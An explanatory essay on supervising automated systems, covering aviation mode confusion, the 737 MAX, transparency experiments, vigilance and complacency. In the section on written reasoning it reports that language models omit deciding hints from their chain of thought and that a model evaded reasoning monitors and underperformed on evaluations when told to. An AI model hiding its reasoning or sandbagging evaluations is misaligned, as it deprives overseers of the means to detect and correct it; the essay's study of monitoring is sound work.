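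Norman's argument fits this accident and the vanishing glideslope symbols well, but it explains mode confusion less completely. Sarter and Woods agree about the feedback but also blame the number of modes, since pilots must learn how each one behaves and interacts with the others. They discuss an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. Its "open descent" mode put the engines at idle and ignored any altitude limits programmed for the descent. Pilots could activate it in three ways, one of which was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. The pilot probably did not realise he had done this, and the crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover.

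A more prominent display or a simpler design, in which selecting an altitude always had the same effect, might have saved that flight. Norman was right that cutting back automation is not the only remedy, but designers who add modes and then displays to explain them also add to what the pilot must know.

### Asiana 214 and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying selected a mode he expected to help the aircraft descend. The aircraft began to climb instead, because the altitude set on the panel was above it. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode labelled HOLD, in which it no longer controlled airspeed, but he believed it would still maintain the speed. The aircraft slowed to more than 30 knots below its target and struck a seawall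 short of the runway, and three passengers died.

In this case, the display showed both HOLD and the falling airspeed. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change of mode. The Board attributed the accident mainly to the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of airspeed, but it also found that the pilot misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together. It criticised the complexity of those systems and the way Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described them. The pilot could not predict how the automation would behave. A brighter label might have caught his eye, but the word "HOLD" does not indicate that nothing is protecting the aircraft's speed.

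The 737 MAX accidents involved software that one of the two crews had never heard of. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Boeing added it so that the MAX would handle like the previous 737. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, examines why MCAS's behaviour was so hard for pilots to follow.

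Other automatic systems on the 737 can also move the stabiliser. If one of them fails and drives the nose down, the pilot's natural response is to pull back on the control column, which triggers a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the stabiliser motor. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so the design disabled this switch whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back therefore stopped the motor if the autopilot was driving it, but not if MCAS was. A pilot who did not know which system was active could not tell which result to expect. Barshi and colleagues call this "apparent non-determinism", because the system looked arbitrary to the pilot even though its designers could predict its behaviour entirely.

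The crew of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, did not know that MCAS existed. A faulty sensor on the left side of the aircraft caused the system to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered 21 activations with the switch on his control column, but he never mentioned what he was doing and may not have been fully conscious of it. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not counter the system enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

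This crew had not been told about MCAS, and they also had no explanation for the alerts they received. Barshi and colleagues stress that the confusion began before MCAS did anything. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column started to shake, which warns of a stall, and alerts then showed that the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about speed and altitude. The one bad sensor caused all of these warnings, but the crew had to work out for themselves which side to believe.

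The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, supposedly knew about MCAS and had reviewed the procedure for disabling it, so disclosure after the first accident was not enough to prevent the second. Barshi and colleagues suggest that designers could close such gaps between the machine's behavior and the pilot's understanding with a conspicuous display of the active mode, an alert or education. They also suggest that formal models of the machine and of the pilot's understanding could reveal these gaps before an aircraft enters service.

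### Systems with no readable rule

MCAS puzzled pilots, but its engineers could read the rule it followed. Engineers may have no such rule to read when a system learns from data. A conventional garden controller contains an instruction such as "if the moisture reading is below 30, open the valve". A neural network trained on years of garden records makes the same decision using thousands or millions of numbers adjusted during training, and usually no single number represents a fact about soil. An engineer can inspect every number and repeat the calculation exactly without learning why the valve opened. Researchers can trace parts of what happens inside such networks, but this seldom fully explains a particular decision.

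Lack of transparency matters most to people who must justify a decision to someone else. In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues accept that a model whose reasons users cannot see may be more efficient in some conditions, but consider it unsuitable for a user who has to defend its recommendations. Lack of transparency also makes errors harder to predict. They mention an image-recognition system that labelled a flagpole as a person. Users judged it harshly, apparently because they were applying human standards, and people who expect a machine to make human mistakes will watch for the wrong errors.

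Developers can still disclose how they built the system. Holder and colleagues recommend telling users, for example in release notes, where the training data came from and how varied and recent they are. This information helps a supervisor locate the competence boundary, but it cannot explain a particular decision, such as why the garden valve opened last night.

### Written reasoning as a partial window

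Language models seem to offer a way round this difficulty. Many of them write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before they answer or act. A supervisor or a second program can read these steps and may find the reason for an action before it happens. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI has said such monitoring helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour in its models. It also notes that a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, described the method as valuable but "fragile".

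A model's written reasoning gives only a partial view of why it acted. The network's calculations produce both the text and the action, and the text need not include everything that influenced the action. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and a model can use a hint on a short question without writing much down, whereas a long task may force more of the real reasoning into the text. Still, the study shows that a plausible chain of thought can omit the deciding factor, which should also worry developers who take an agent's written plan as a guide to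 its actions.

Reasoning that reveals a problem is therefore much better evidence than reasoning that looks clean. Suppose that an agent misbehaves in one task out of 100, and that its text reveals this 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. After reading clean reasoning, a supervisor can put the chance of misbehaviour at about 0.2 per cent:

(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99) ≈ 0.002

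If the text reveals misbehaviour only 25 per cent of the time, a clean reading lowers the supervisor's estimate of the chance of misbehaviour slightly, from 1 per cent to about 0.75 per cent.

A decline in what the text reveals therefore matters even when the model behaves well. OpenAI reported such a decline on 3 September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is better able than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to control what appears in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can work from the reasoning. In tests where OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, including when it deliberately underperformed in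 evaluations.

OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, which is different from a model doing so unprompted. The company found no evidence that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and takes this as a sign that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also judges Astra better behaved than its predecessor. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

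That last figure is encouraging but hard to interpret alongside the others. If the flagging process relied even partly on the written reasoning, a model that wrote less incriminating text would be flagged less often even if it behaved no better. Checks on what the model did, such as which files it changed, do not have this weakness. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

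Supervisors may see even less of a model's reasoning if developers change how models compute. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers of the network several times before producing each piece of text, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing anything people can read. The safety experts whom Fortune (2026) interviewed feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Their concern did not depend on the design necessarily making Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

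## Does showing more help the supervisor?

The case for transparency depends on supervisors catching more of a machine's mistakes when they see more of what it is doing. For that to happen, the information must exist and be accurate, the supervisor must have time to read it, it must show that the machine is wrong, and the supervisor must then act.

Suppose the owner of the garden controller adds a thermometer to its display to catch the frozen-probe fault. This prevents a flood only if the thermometer works and the owner looks at it on a freezing night, knows that frozen soil reads as dry, and goes out to shut the valve. If each of these four steps succeeds four times out of five when the earlier ones have succeeded, the thermometer prevents about 41 per cent of the floods (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Improving one step achieves little if another usually fails, so an experiment that measures only people's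 understanding of a machine cannot show that they supervise it better.

### A favourable result

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested all the steps together. College students played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a preferred plan and an alternative, and the student decided what the vehicles should do. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. One showed the basic plan, another added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest also gave the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. With each display, the agent was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions.

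The more the display showed, the better the students were at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, and the more they trusted the agent. Their workload and response time did not increase. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen. According to *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency and Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018), the fullest display again produced the best decisions without adding workload, but this time people took longer to respond.

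These conditions suited transparency. The agent failed so often that anyone using it had good reason to check its plans. Its errors also came from facts it had not considered, so a participant who knew those facts could compare them with the agent's reasoning. For example, if the display showed that a plan avoided a road that was clear according to the intelligence report, the mistake was easy to find. A supervisor who has no information beyond what the machine has considered cannot make this comparison.

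### Accurate information in the right place

Researchers can make sure an experimental display is accurate, but designers of real systems often can't. One example is the language models whose written reasoning left out the hint that had decided their answer.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, measured the effects of making an explanation less faithful. They gave each square of a five-by-five grid a value that a software agent would gain by crossing it. Participants saw a coloured map that sorted the squares into one to eight groups, but not the values themselves. Some maps grouped squares by similar value, and others by something irrelevant, such as column. Participants then ranked a set of features by importance and drew what they thought was the best path across the grid.

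The researchers defined a map's "distortion" as how far off a person's best possible predictions of the values from the map would be. The analysis covered 45 of the 51 participants. The more distorted the map, the worse they understood the agent. The correlation between distortion and the ranking score was −0.97 on a grid whose values fell steadily with distance from one square, and −0.83 on a grid with random values. The correlations between distortion and the path score were −0.63 and −0.68, respectively.

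A second experiment, with 47 people, used colours instead of squares. Distortion still made the rankings worse, though less so (−0.47 and −0.40), but it had no clear relationship with the quality of the path. Sanneman and colleagues suggest this was because some people found the best path by guessing, and because the map was no longer drawn on the grid where people had to plan, so they had to translate one picture into the other. Accurate information may therefore be of little use if it appears away from the task.

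The benefit of showing more also depends on the kind of automation the display describes. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), who study nuclear control rooms, conclude in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* that transparency may be a powerful remedy where automation acts unseen on individual components of a complex system. They advise caution in extending this conclusion to automation that behaves more like an agent. One possible reason is that a sensor can report the state of a valve, whereas someone has to choose what to include in a summary of an agent's reasons.

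### Time to read, and the price of understanding

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much more time and effort people need when they are shown extra information. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) describes a 2014 study by Helldin in which people classified targets without help, with an agent's proposed answer, or with both the answer and the agent's reasoning. Seeing the reasoning improved performance but slowed decisions and raised workload. The display with the reasoning contained far more information than the others, and participants said more training would have helped them decide better and faster.

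Chan also describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which information about the context of an agent's decision improved performance only when the task was demanding. This is surprising, because one would expect extra information to do the most harm when people are busiest. Perhaps people could manage the easy version of the task without the information. More information can help a busy supervisor if it replaces work they would otherwise have to do.

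Sanneman and colleagues express the trade-off between understanding and workload with a method from information theory called the information bottleneck. Let *X* be the full details of a situation, *Z* what the display shows, and *Y* what the supervisor needs to predict. The best display maximises

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

The first term measures how much the display reveals about what matters, and the second measures how much detail it contains, which the researchers call its complexity. Both are in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The number β sets how heavily detail counts against a display, so a designer would choose a higher value for a busier supervisor.

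Suppose the garden controller's moisture readings run from 0 to 99, all equally common, and it opens the valve when the reading is below 30. Its owner wants to know whether the valve will open.

| Display | Complexity, in bits | Information about the valve, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The exact reading | 6.6 | 0.88 |
| A lamp that lights below 30 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| A lamp that lights below 50 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

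The lamp set at 30 gives as much information about the valve as the exact number does, with about an eighth of the detail. The lamp set at 50 is slightly more complex and much less useful, so cutting detail does not guarantee a good summary.

Sanneman and colleagues tested whether complexity in this sense corresponds to the effort people feel, which they measured with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. On the random grid, people reported higher workload with more complex maps (a correlation of 0.53). The other three correlations were also positive, at 0.18 to 0.24, but none was statistically significant on its own. When they combined the two tasks within each experiment and accounted for differences between people, the relationship was significant in both experiments. These results are better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for its size. Participants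 also had no time limit in these experiments.

The National Academies want transparency "without information overload", and consider it especially important for AI that is brittle or changes as it learns. They suggest research into letting people study a system's behaviour in briefings before an operation and reviews afterwards, when they have less to do. This would move some of the reading to quieter periods, but supervisors could not use it to detect a fault as it happens.

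### Understanding a machine and catching its errors

The lamp set at 30 predicts the valve perfectly, but when it lights up on a frosty night, the owner cannot tell that the soil is frozen. The formula produces a display that is good for predicting *Y*, so whether the display helps the supervisor depends on the designer's choice of *Y*. A display designed to predict what the machine will do can omit the information that would show the machine is wrong. Similarly, participants in the grid experiments had to learn what the agent valued but did not have to catch its mistakes.

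In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some could see how the model calculated its estimate from features such as floor area, while others saw only the estimate. The models gave identical predictions. People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its estimates. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the amount of information on the screen made unusual apartments harder to notice.

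That model was far simpler than current AI. This makes the result more troubling in one respect, because people still missed the model's errors even though its workings were short enough to display completely and accurately.

Supervisors may do better with evidence that lets them check the system's answer. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), Akash, McMahon and colleagues had 221 people search simulated buildings for gunmen, and analysed the results of 196. A robot scouted each building and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. The simplest display showed the robot's finding and its recommendation. A fuller one added a reading of the danger level, and the fullest also showed seven thermal images from inside the building.

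The robot was right 70 per cent of the time, and half the buildings contained gunmen. When it reported an empty building, there was therefore still a 30 per cent chance of meeting them. Light armour would then take nine seconds on average:

3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9

Heavy armour always took seven. Following the robot's advice to wear light armour therefore took longer on average, though the advice was usually right. Following it saved time only if the participant could tell from the other information which buildings were really empty. Nobody had told participants how often the robot was wrong.

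Akash and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these choices. In most situations, people who had been following the robot's recommendations were most likely to stop when they had the thermal images. The researchers take this as a sign that the images helped people avoid faulty advice. They call the change a loss of trust, although they inferred trust from whether people followed the recommendation.

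The images were also the display most likely to keep people in a state of high workload. The middle display was less likely to do so than the simplest one, perhaps because the simplest one gave people too little information to be sure what to choose. The researchers inferred workload from response time, so the result for the images may partly reflect the time it takes to look at seven pictures.

No single amount of information suited every situation in this model, so Akash and colleagues let software adjust the display to a person's estimated trust and workload. They report that this can improve the joint performance of person and machine. Letting operators choose how much they see seems less promising. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that greater transparency made people's use of automation more accurate, but that letting people select the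 level was no better than fixing it.

### Acting on what the display shows

A supervisor who has the right information may still accept the machine's answer. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe two experiments that examined this tendency with RoboLeader, a software agent that recommended route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. Participants did several other tasks at the same time. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour.

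When participants knew little about the alternative route, receiving a reason made them less complacent and improved their choices without adding to the workload they reported. Adding the age of the report cancelled this benefit, and participants did about as badly as those given no reason. An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret because the fog may have cleared or thickened since. The two groups that performed worse also reported more trust in RoboLeader, so a rise in trust is a poor measure of whether a display works.

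In the other experiment, participants had information about both routes, and seeing reasons no longer helped participants overall. Among those who saw reasons, people who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than those who had not. Designers therefore cannot assume that an explanation that helps one operator will help another.

Explanations can also persuade. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI assistant about as accurate as they were. They did better with the assistant than without it, but explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's answer whether it was right or wrong.

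Those assistants predate today's chatbots, but fluent explanations from language models have had a similar effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 308 people who used a model's answers to factual questions. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response cited sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Both features gave the reader something to check. Contradictions help only when the model produces them, though, and a model that writes better may produce fewer.

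Showing uncertainty is another way to help people tell good answers from bad ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence helped people distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. A brittle system may be as confident outside its competence boundary as inside it, like the flight planner that treated the weather forecast as certain.

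These experiments used single questions and answers. Someone who supervises an AI agent may have to read a record of hundreds of steps, and there is less reason to expect them to find the one that contradicts the rest.

### How often the machine was wrong

Reviews of the research are cautiously favourable to showing the supervisor more. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) examined five studies and found that information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, while further information sometimes made it worse. Workload and response time seemed unaffected. Only one study measured situation awareness, which improved when the display gave reasons and predicted outcomes, but not when the display also showed uncertainty. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed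 17 controlled experiments. Overall, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance, generally without adding workload, but the effects varied with the task and the type of agent.

However, an average across cases depends on how often the machine fails, so it can conceal worse supervision. Suppose that an explanation raises acceptance of right answers from 80 to 90 per cent and of wrong answers from 50 to 70 per cent. Suppose also that people who reject an answer always do the opposite of what the machine advised, so they decide correctly whenever they reject a wrong answer. If the machine is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, the explanation leads to 90 more good decisions on those cases and 20 more bad ones on the rest. An experiment would show a clear improvement, even though people now catch only 30 of the machine's 100 errors instead of 50. If the machine is right in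 only 600 cases, the same explanation leads to 60 more good decisions and 80 more bad ones, and the experiment would show that it did harm.

For a supervisor who must catch failures, the results on wrong answers matter more than the average results. When the machine was wrong, the displays that helped gave people something to check its answer against. Mercado's students could compare the agent's reasoning with facts it had missed, and the readers of cited sources could look for support elsewhere. A clear explanation of how the machine reached its answer helped people less when they had nothing to compare it with, and in the apartment experiments it made them worse at catching large errors. A designer who can add only one item to a crowded screen should probably choose independent evidence over a fuller explanation, and put it where the supervisor is already looking.

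Even in the experiments that tested failures, failures were common. Mercado's agent was wrong in three of eight missions and Akash's robot in three of ten buildings, so participants met an error at least every few minutes. The supervisor of a reliable system may see hundreds of correct decisions before a wrong one, and must still be reading the display when it comes.

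## Monitoring workload: why watching is hard work

Much of a supervisor's monitoring workload goes unrecorded. A person who checks a display forty times in an hour and finds nothing wrong has worked steadily, but the log for that hour is empty, so a manager who reads it may think the job is easy.

### Clumsy automation

Average workload is a poor guide to whether a supervisor can cope. Suppose that an operator who runs a process by hand has 40 minutes of work in every hour of an eight-hour shift. Automation cuts this to 10 minutes in seven of the hours, but in the other hour a fault creates 90 minutes of diagnosis and manual control. The average has halved, from 40 minutes an hour to 20, but the operator now has one hour with 30 minutes more work than they can do in it.

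Earl Wiener, who surveyed the Boeing 757 pilots mentioned earlier, called this pattern "clumsy automation". The automation lightens the work when there is little to do and adds to it when people are already busy. For example, a flight management computer needs almost no attention in cruise. But if air traffic control changes the runway shortly before landing, one of the pilots may have to type in a new approach while the crew is slowing the aircraft and looking out for traffic.

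Lack of practice makes such peaks harder to handle. The 2022 National Academies report warns that newcomers who only ever oversee automation may never acquire the manual skills they need when it fails. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit a reduced workload. If they are right, the operator in the example faces the 90 minutes of work with less capacity than usual after the quiet hours. The theory is hard to test because researchers cannot observe capacity directly and may infer it from the poor performance it is supposed to explain.

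### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more of the faint blips on their screens as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his main results in 1948.

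Mackworth's participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a blank white face in equal steps, one per second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and they had to report the jump. There were 12 double jumps in 20 minutes according to Shalev (*Mackworth's clock is still ticking*), or about 12 per half-hour according to Gizmodo (*How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*). At either rate, at least 99 per cent of the steps required no response.

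Participants detected about 10 per cent fewer jumps after the first half-hour, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, and their performance then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. This decline in detecting rare signals during a watch is called the vigilance decrement. Later experiments found it in many other tasks. The decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15.

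Mackworth also varied the conditions. Shalev recounts that people who took a 30-minute break after the first half-hour recovered completely. Others had to listen for a telephone while they watched the clock. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when it came after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder. A third group also had a display of an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and was told to expect more signals then. This made no difference, so knowing that the watch matters may not be enough to keep people vigilant.

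The effect is well known, but its size is uncertain. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted the results of 37 studies together and complained that nearly all of them left out important details of their methods. Few gave people much practice or established how many signals the same people could detect when fresh. Teichner found that the loss for stationary signals, such as a spot of light, developed quickly but was small. Moving signals produced larger losses, which he attributed partly to tired eyes. Mackworth's clock used a moving signal, so some of the decrement it produced may have little to do with attention.

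### Boredom or depleted attention?

For decades, researchers usually saw watching as undemanding and blamed the vigilance decrement on underload, meaning that too little happens to keep people alert and their attention drifts. The rival account is that continuous watching uses up attention faster than a person can restore it. Helton and Russell (2015) describe the depleted resource as a specific set of mental processes rather than a general store of willpower.

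The explanations predict different experiences of the task. If underload is the cause, people should find watching easy. But people in vigilance experiments report high workload on standard questionnaires, which Grier et al. (2003) regard as consistent with a decline in mental resources and not with low arousal. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, add that keeping watch leaves people less engaged and more distressed, and that harder tasks strengthen both effects. These reports refute the idea that watching is restful, but they are weaker evidence against boredom as a cause, because staying attentive to something boring is tiring and unpleasant.

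A more direct test is to make the task busier, which should help people who are underloaded and hurt people whose attention is running out. The National Academies chapter reports that when events come faster, people detect fewer signals and their performance declines more steeply, even if the proportion of events that are signals stays the same. Irregular timing also hurts performance, presumably because it removes the short rests people take between predictable events. In one experiment with three displays instead of one, detection fell from the first signal onwards.

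Other results suggest the opposite. In a series of experiments with between 6 and 36 possible sources of signals, people showed little or no decrement over several hours, though they missed many signals throughout. Later work found that extra mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level. People who had practiced a task for hundreds of trials, until they could do it almost without effort, also detected signals at a steady rate.

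Physiological tests were slow to explain why detection declines during a watch, because common measures of arousal, such as heart rate and skin conductance, do not reliably track vigilance. Studies of blood flow in the brain have been more informative. Blood flow slows as detection declines, but it does not slow in people who look at the same display with nothing to detect. Those people should be the most bored, so boredom alone is unlikely to explain the slowing.

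Depletion therefore has the better evidence, but it does not explain everything. Mackworth's participants improved as soon as they received a telephone call, which cannot refill an exhausted supply of attention. People may have more attention available than they choose to give a dull task. The two theories differ on whether to give a tired watcher more to do, but shorter watches make sense under both. According to Noyes, Mackworth found that shorter spells, breaks and feedback all improved performance.

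### Where to set the threshold

A watcher can notice something unusual and still miss a signal, because they also have to decide whether what they saw is worth reporting. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 actions taken by an automated system, 10 of which are faulty. If the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the faulty actions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones, they will flag 8 faulty actions and about 50 sound ones, so roughly one flag in seven is right.

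Signal detection theory describes this reviewer with two numbers. Each action gives an impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty actions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, it is

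d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.05) ≈ 0.84 + 1.64 ≈ 2.5

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The threshold is a separate matter. The same reviewer, with the same sensitivity, could be quicker or slower to raise a flag:

| Threshold | Faulty actions caught, of 10 | Sound actions flagged, of 990 | Share of flags that are right | A miss costs this many times a false flag |
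|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.5 | 198 | 1 in 22 | 270 |
| As in the example | 8.0 | 50 | 1 in 7 | 36 |
| High | 5.6 | 10 | 1 in 3 | 7 |

The last column gives the costs at which each threshold would be the best choice. A reviewer should flag an action when the evidence makes a fault likely enough to justify the trouble, that is, when

P(evidence if faulty) / P(evidence if sound) > (990 / 10) × (cost of a false flag / cost of a miss)

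The first factor on the right increases as faults become rarer. If only 1 action in 1,000 were faulty, it would rise from 99 to 999, and the best threshold would also rise. A reviewer who becomes more reluctant to flag actions as faults become rarer may therefore be acting sensibly, provided that a miss does no more harm than before.

Much of the vigilance decrement seems to be a rise in people's threshold for reporting a signal. As a watch goes on, people usually report fewer real signals and also raise fewer false alarms, whereas a loss of sensitivity alone would not reduce both. The National Academies chapter suggests that people may be learning how rare signals are. Practice sessions often contain far more signals than the watch, so people begin with a threshold that is too low. Sensitivity seems to decline mainly in very demanding tasks, where signals are hard to distinguish, events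 come quickly or the watcher has to hold something in memory.

Teichner rejected this analysis for most vigilance experiments. Practised observers raise very few false alarms, so the estimate of sensitivity depends on a handful of errors. If they raise none, the formula gives no finite value. He also doubted that people learn the true frequency of signals in one or two sessions. His objections apply less to the reviewer in the example, who raises dozens of false flags and has months to learn how rarely faults appear.

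Over those months, the reviewer learns that following up a flag wastes time about six times in seven, which is discouraging. Scoring reviewers by overall accuracy creates an even worse incentive, because it rewards those who do no work. The reviewer in the example judges about 949 of the 1,000 actions correctly, while a colleague who approves everything without looking is right 990 times. That colleague will also clear the queue faster, and may go unnoticed until one of the 10 faulty actions causes visible harm.

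### Complacency, or a sensible use of attention?

Complacency means checking a usually reliable system less than its actual risk of failure warrants. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided what they describe as the first experimental evidence of its effects in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They ran two experiments on a simple flight simulator. Over four 30-minute sessions, 40 people had to keep an aircraft on track by hand and manage its fuel while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

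For some participants, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied. When monitoring was their only task, however, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

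That last result complicates the comparison with Mackworth's clock. The participants could evidently monitor well throughout the experiment, but they stopped when they also had an aircraft to steer. Tracking and fuel management needed constant input, and neglecting them had immediate consequences. The automated task needed no intervention most of the time, so it was an obvious one to watch less closely.

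The psychologist Neville Moray objected to calling missed failures complacency. The aviation consultancy Aerossurance, in its article *Complacency*, quotes Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki as saying that to use the label is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Someone monitoring several displays cannot look at all of them at once, so even a perfect strategy will miss some events. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator looked less often than they should have, and a missed failure does not establish that.

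How often a person should look depends on the cost of looking. Suppose that the owner of the garden controller spends *c* minutes on each check, that faults begin at a rate of λ per day, and that each day a fault goes unnoticed creates *d* minutes of repair work. If the owner checks every *T* days, a fault runs for *T*/2 days on average before discovery. When faults are rare, the total cost per day is approximately

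c / T + λdT / 2

and the interval that minimises it is

T = √(2c / λd)

If a check takes two minutes, the controller fails once in 100 days, and each day of delay adds an hour of repairs, the owner should check about every two and a half days. If a better controller fails only once in 400 days, the interval doubles to about five days. An owner who follows this rule will still find some waterlogged beds, and it would be unfair to call that owner complacent, though the criticism would be fair for one who checks only once a month.

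Parasuraman and colleagues measured whether people detected failures, not how often they looked, although their study is sometimes read as evidence that people neglect monitoring.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides the missing standard for a similar flight simulation. It works out the best way to divide attention among the tasks and compares this with what people did in an earlier experiment. Unlike in the garden, the best strategy in this model did not depend on how reliable the automation was. People whose automation had constant, high reliability used their attention less efficiently than that strategy would have allowed.

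The model therefore gives some support to the charge of complacency, even by Moray's standard. But this result depends on the weights the modellers assigned to each task, which participants had to guess. In real work, the employer often sets these weights. If a company measures its operators on output and seldom asks about checks, operators who check less are responding to what the company rewards.

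### Drivers who watch the car drive

Partial driving automation has given this task to millions of people without special training. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Test operators have the same job. The operator in the Tempe crash was looking away from the road.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Tesla's Autopilot for more than two years and published its findings in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, and set aside about half because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was irrelevant. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In 59 of the crashes that the agency examined, the hazard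 was visible for at least five seconds before the crash, and in 19 of these it was visible for at least ten.

These figures show that some drivers had stopped watching for long periods, but not how common this is, because crash data leave out drivers who noticed a hazard and braked in time. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's methods for keeping drivers engaged were too weak for a system that let them do so little. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more warnings, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall was adequate.

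Warnings can also teach drivers how to satisfy the warning system. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention, about one every three miles. Roughly half of the reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to register. The drivers learned to respond sooner, usually by nudging the wheel. A nudge shows that the driver noticed the reminder, but it is weak evidence that the driver was watching the road.

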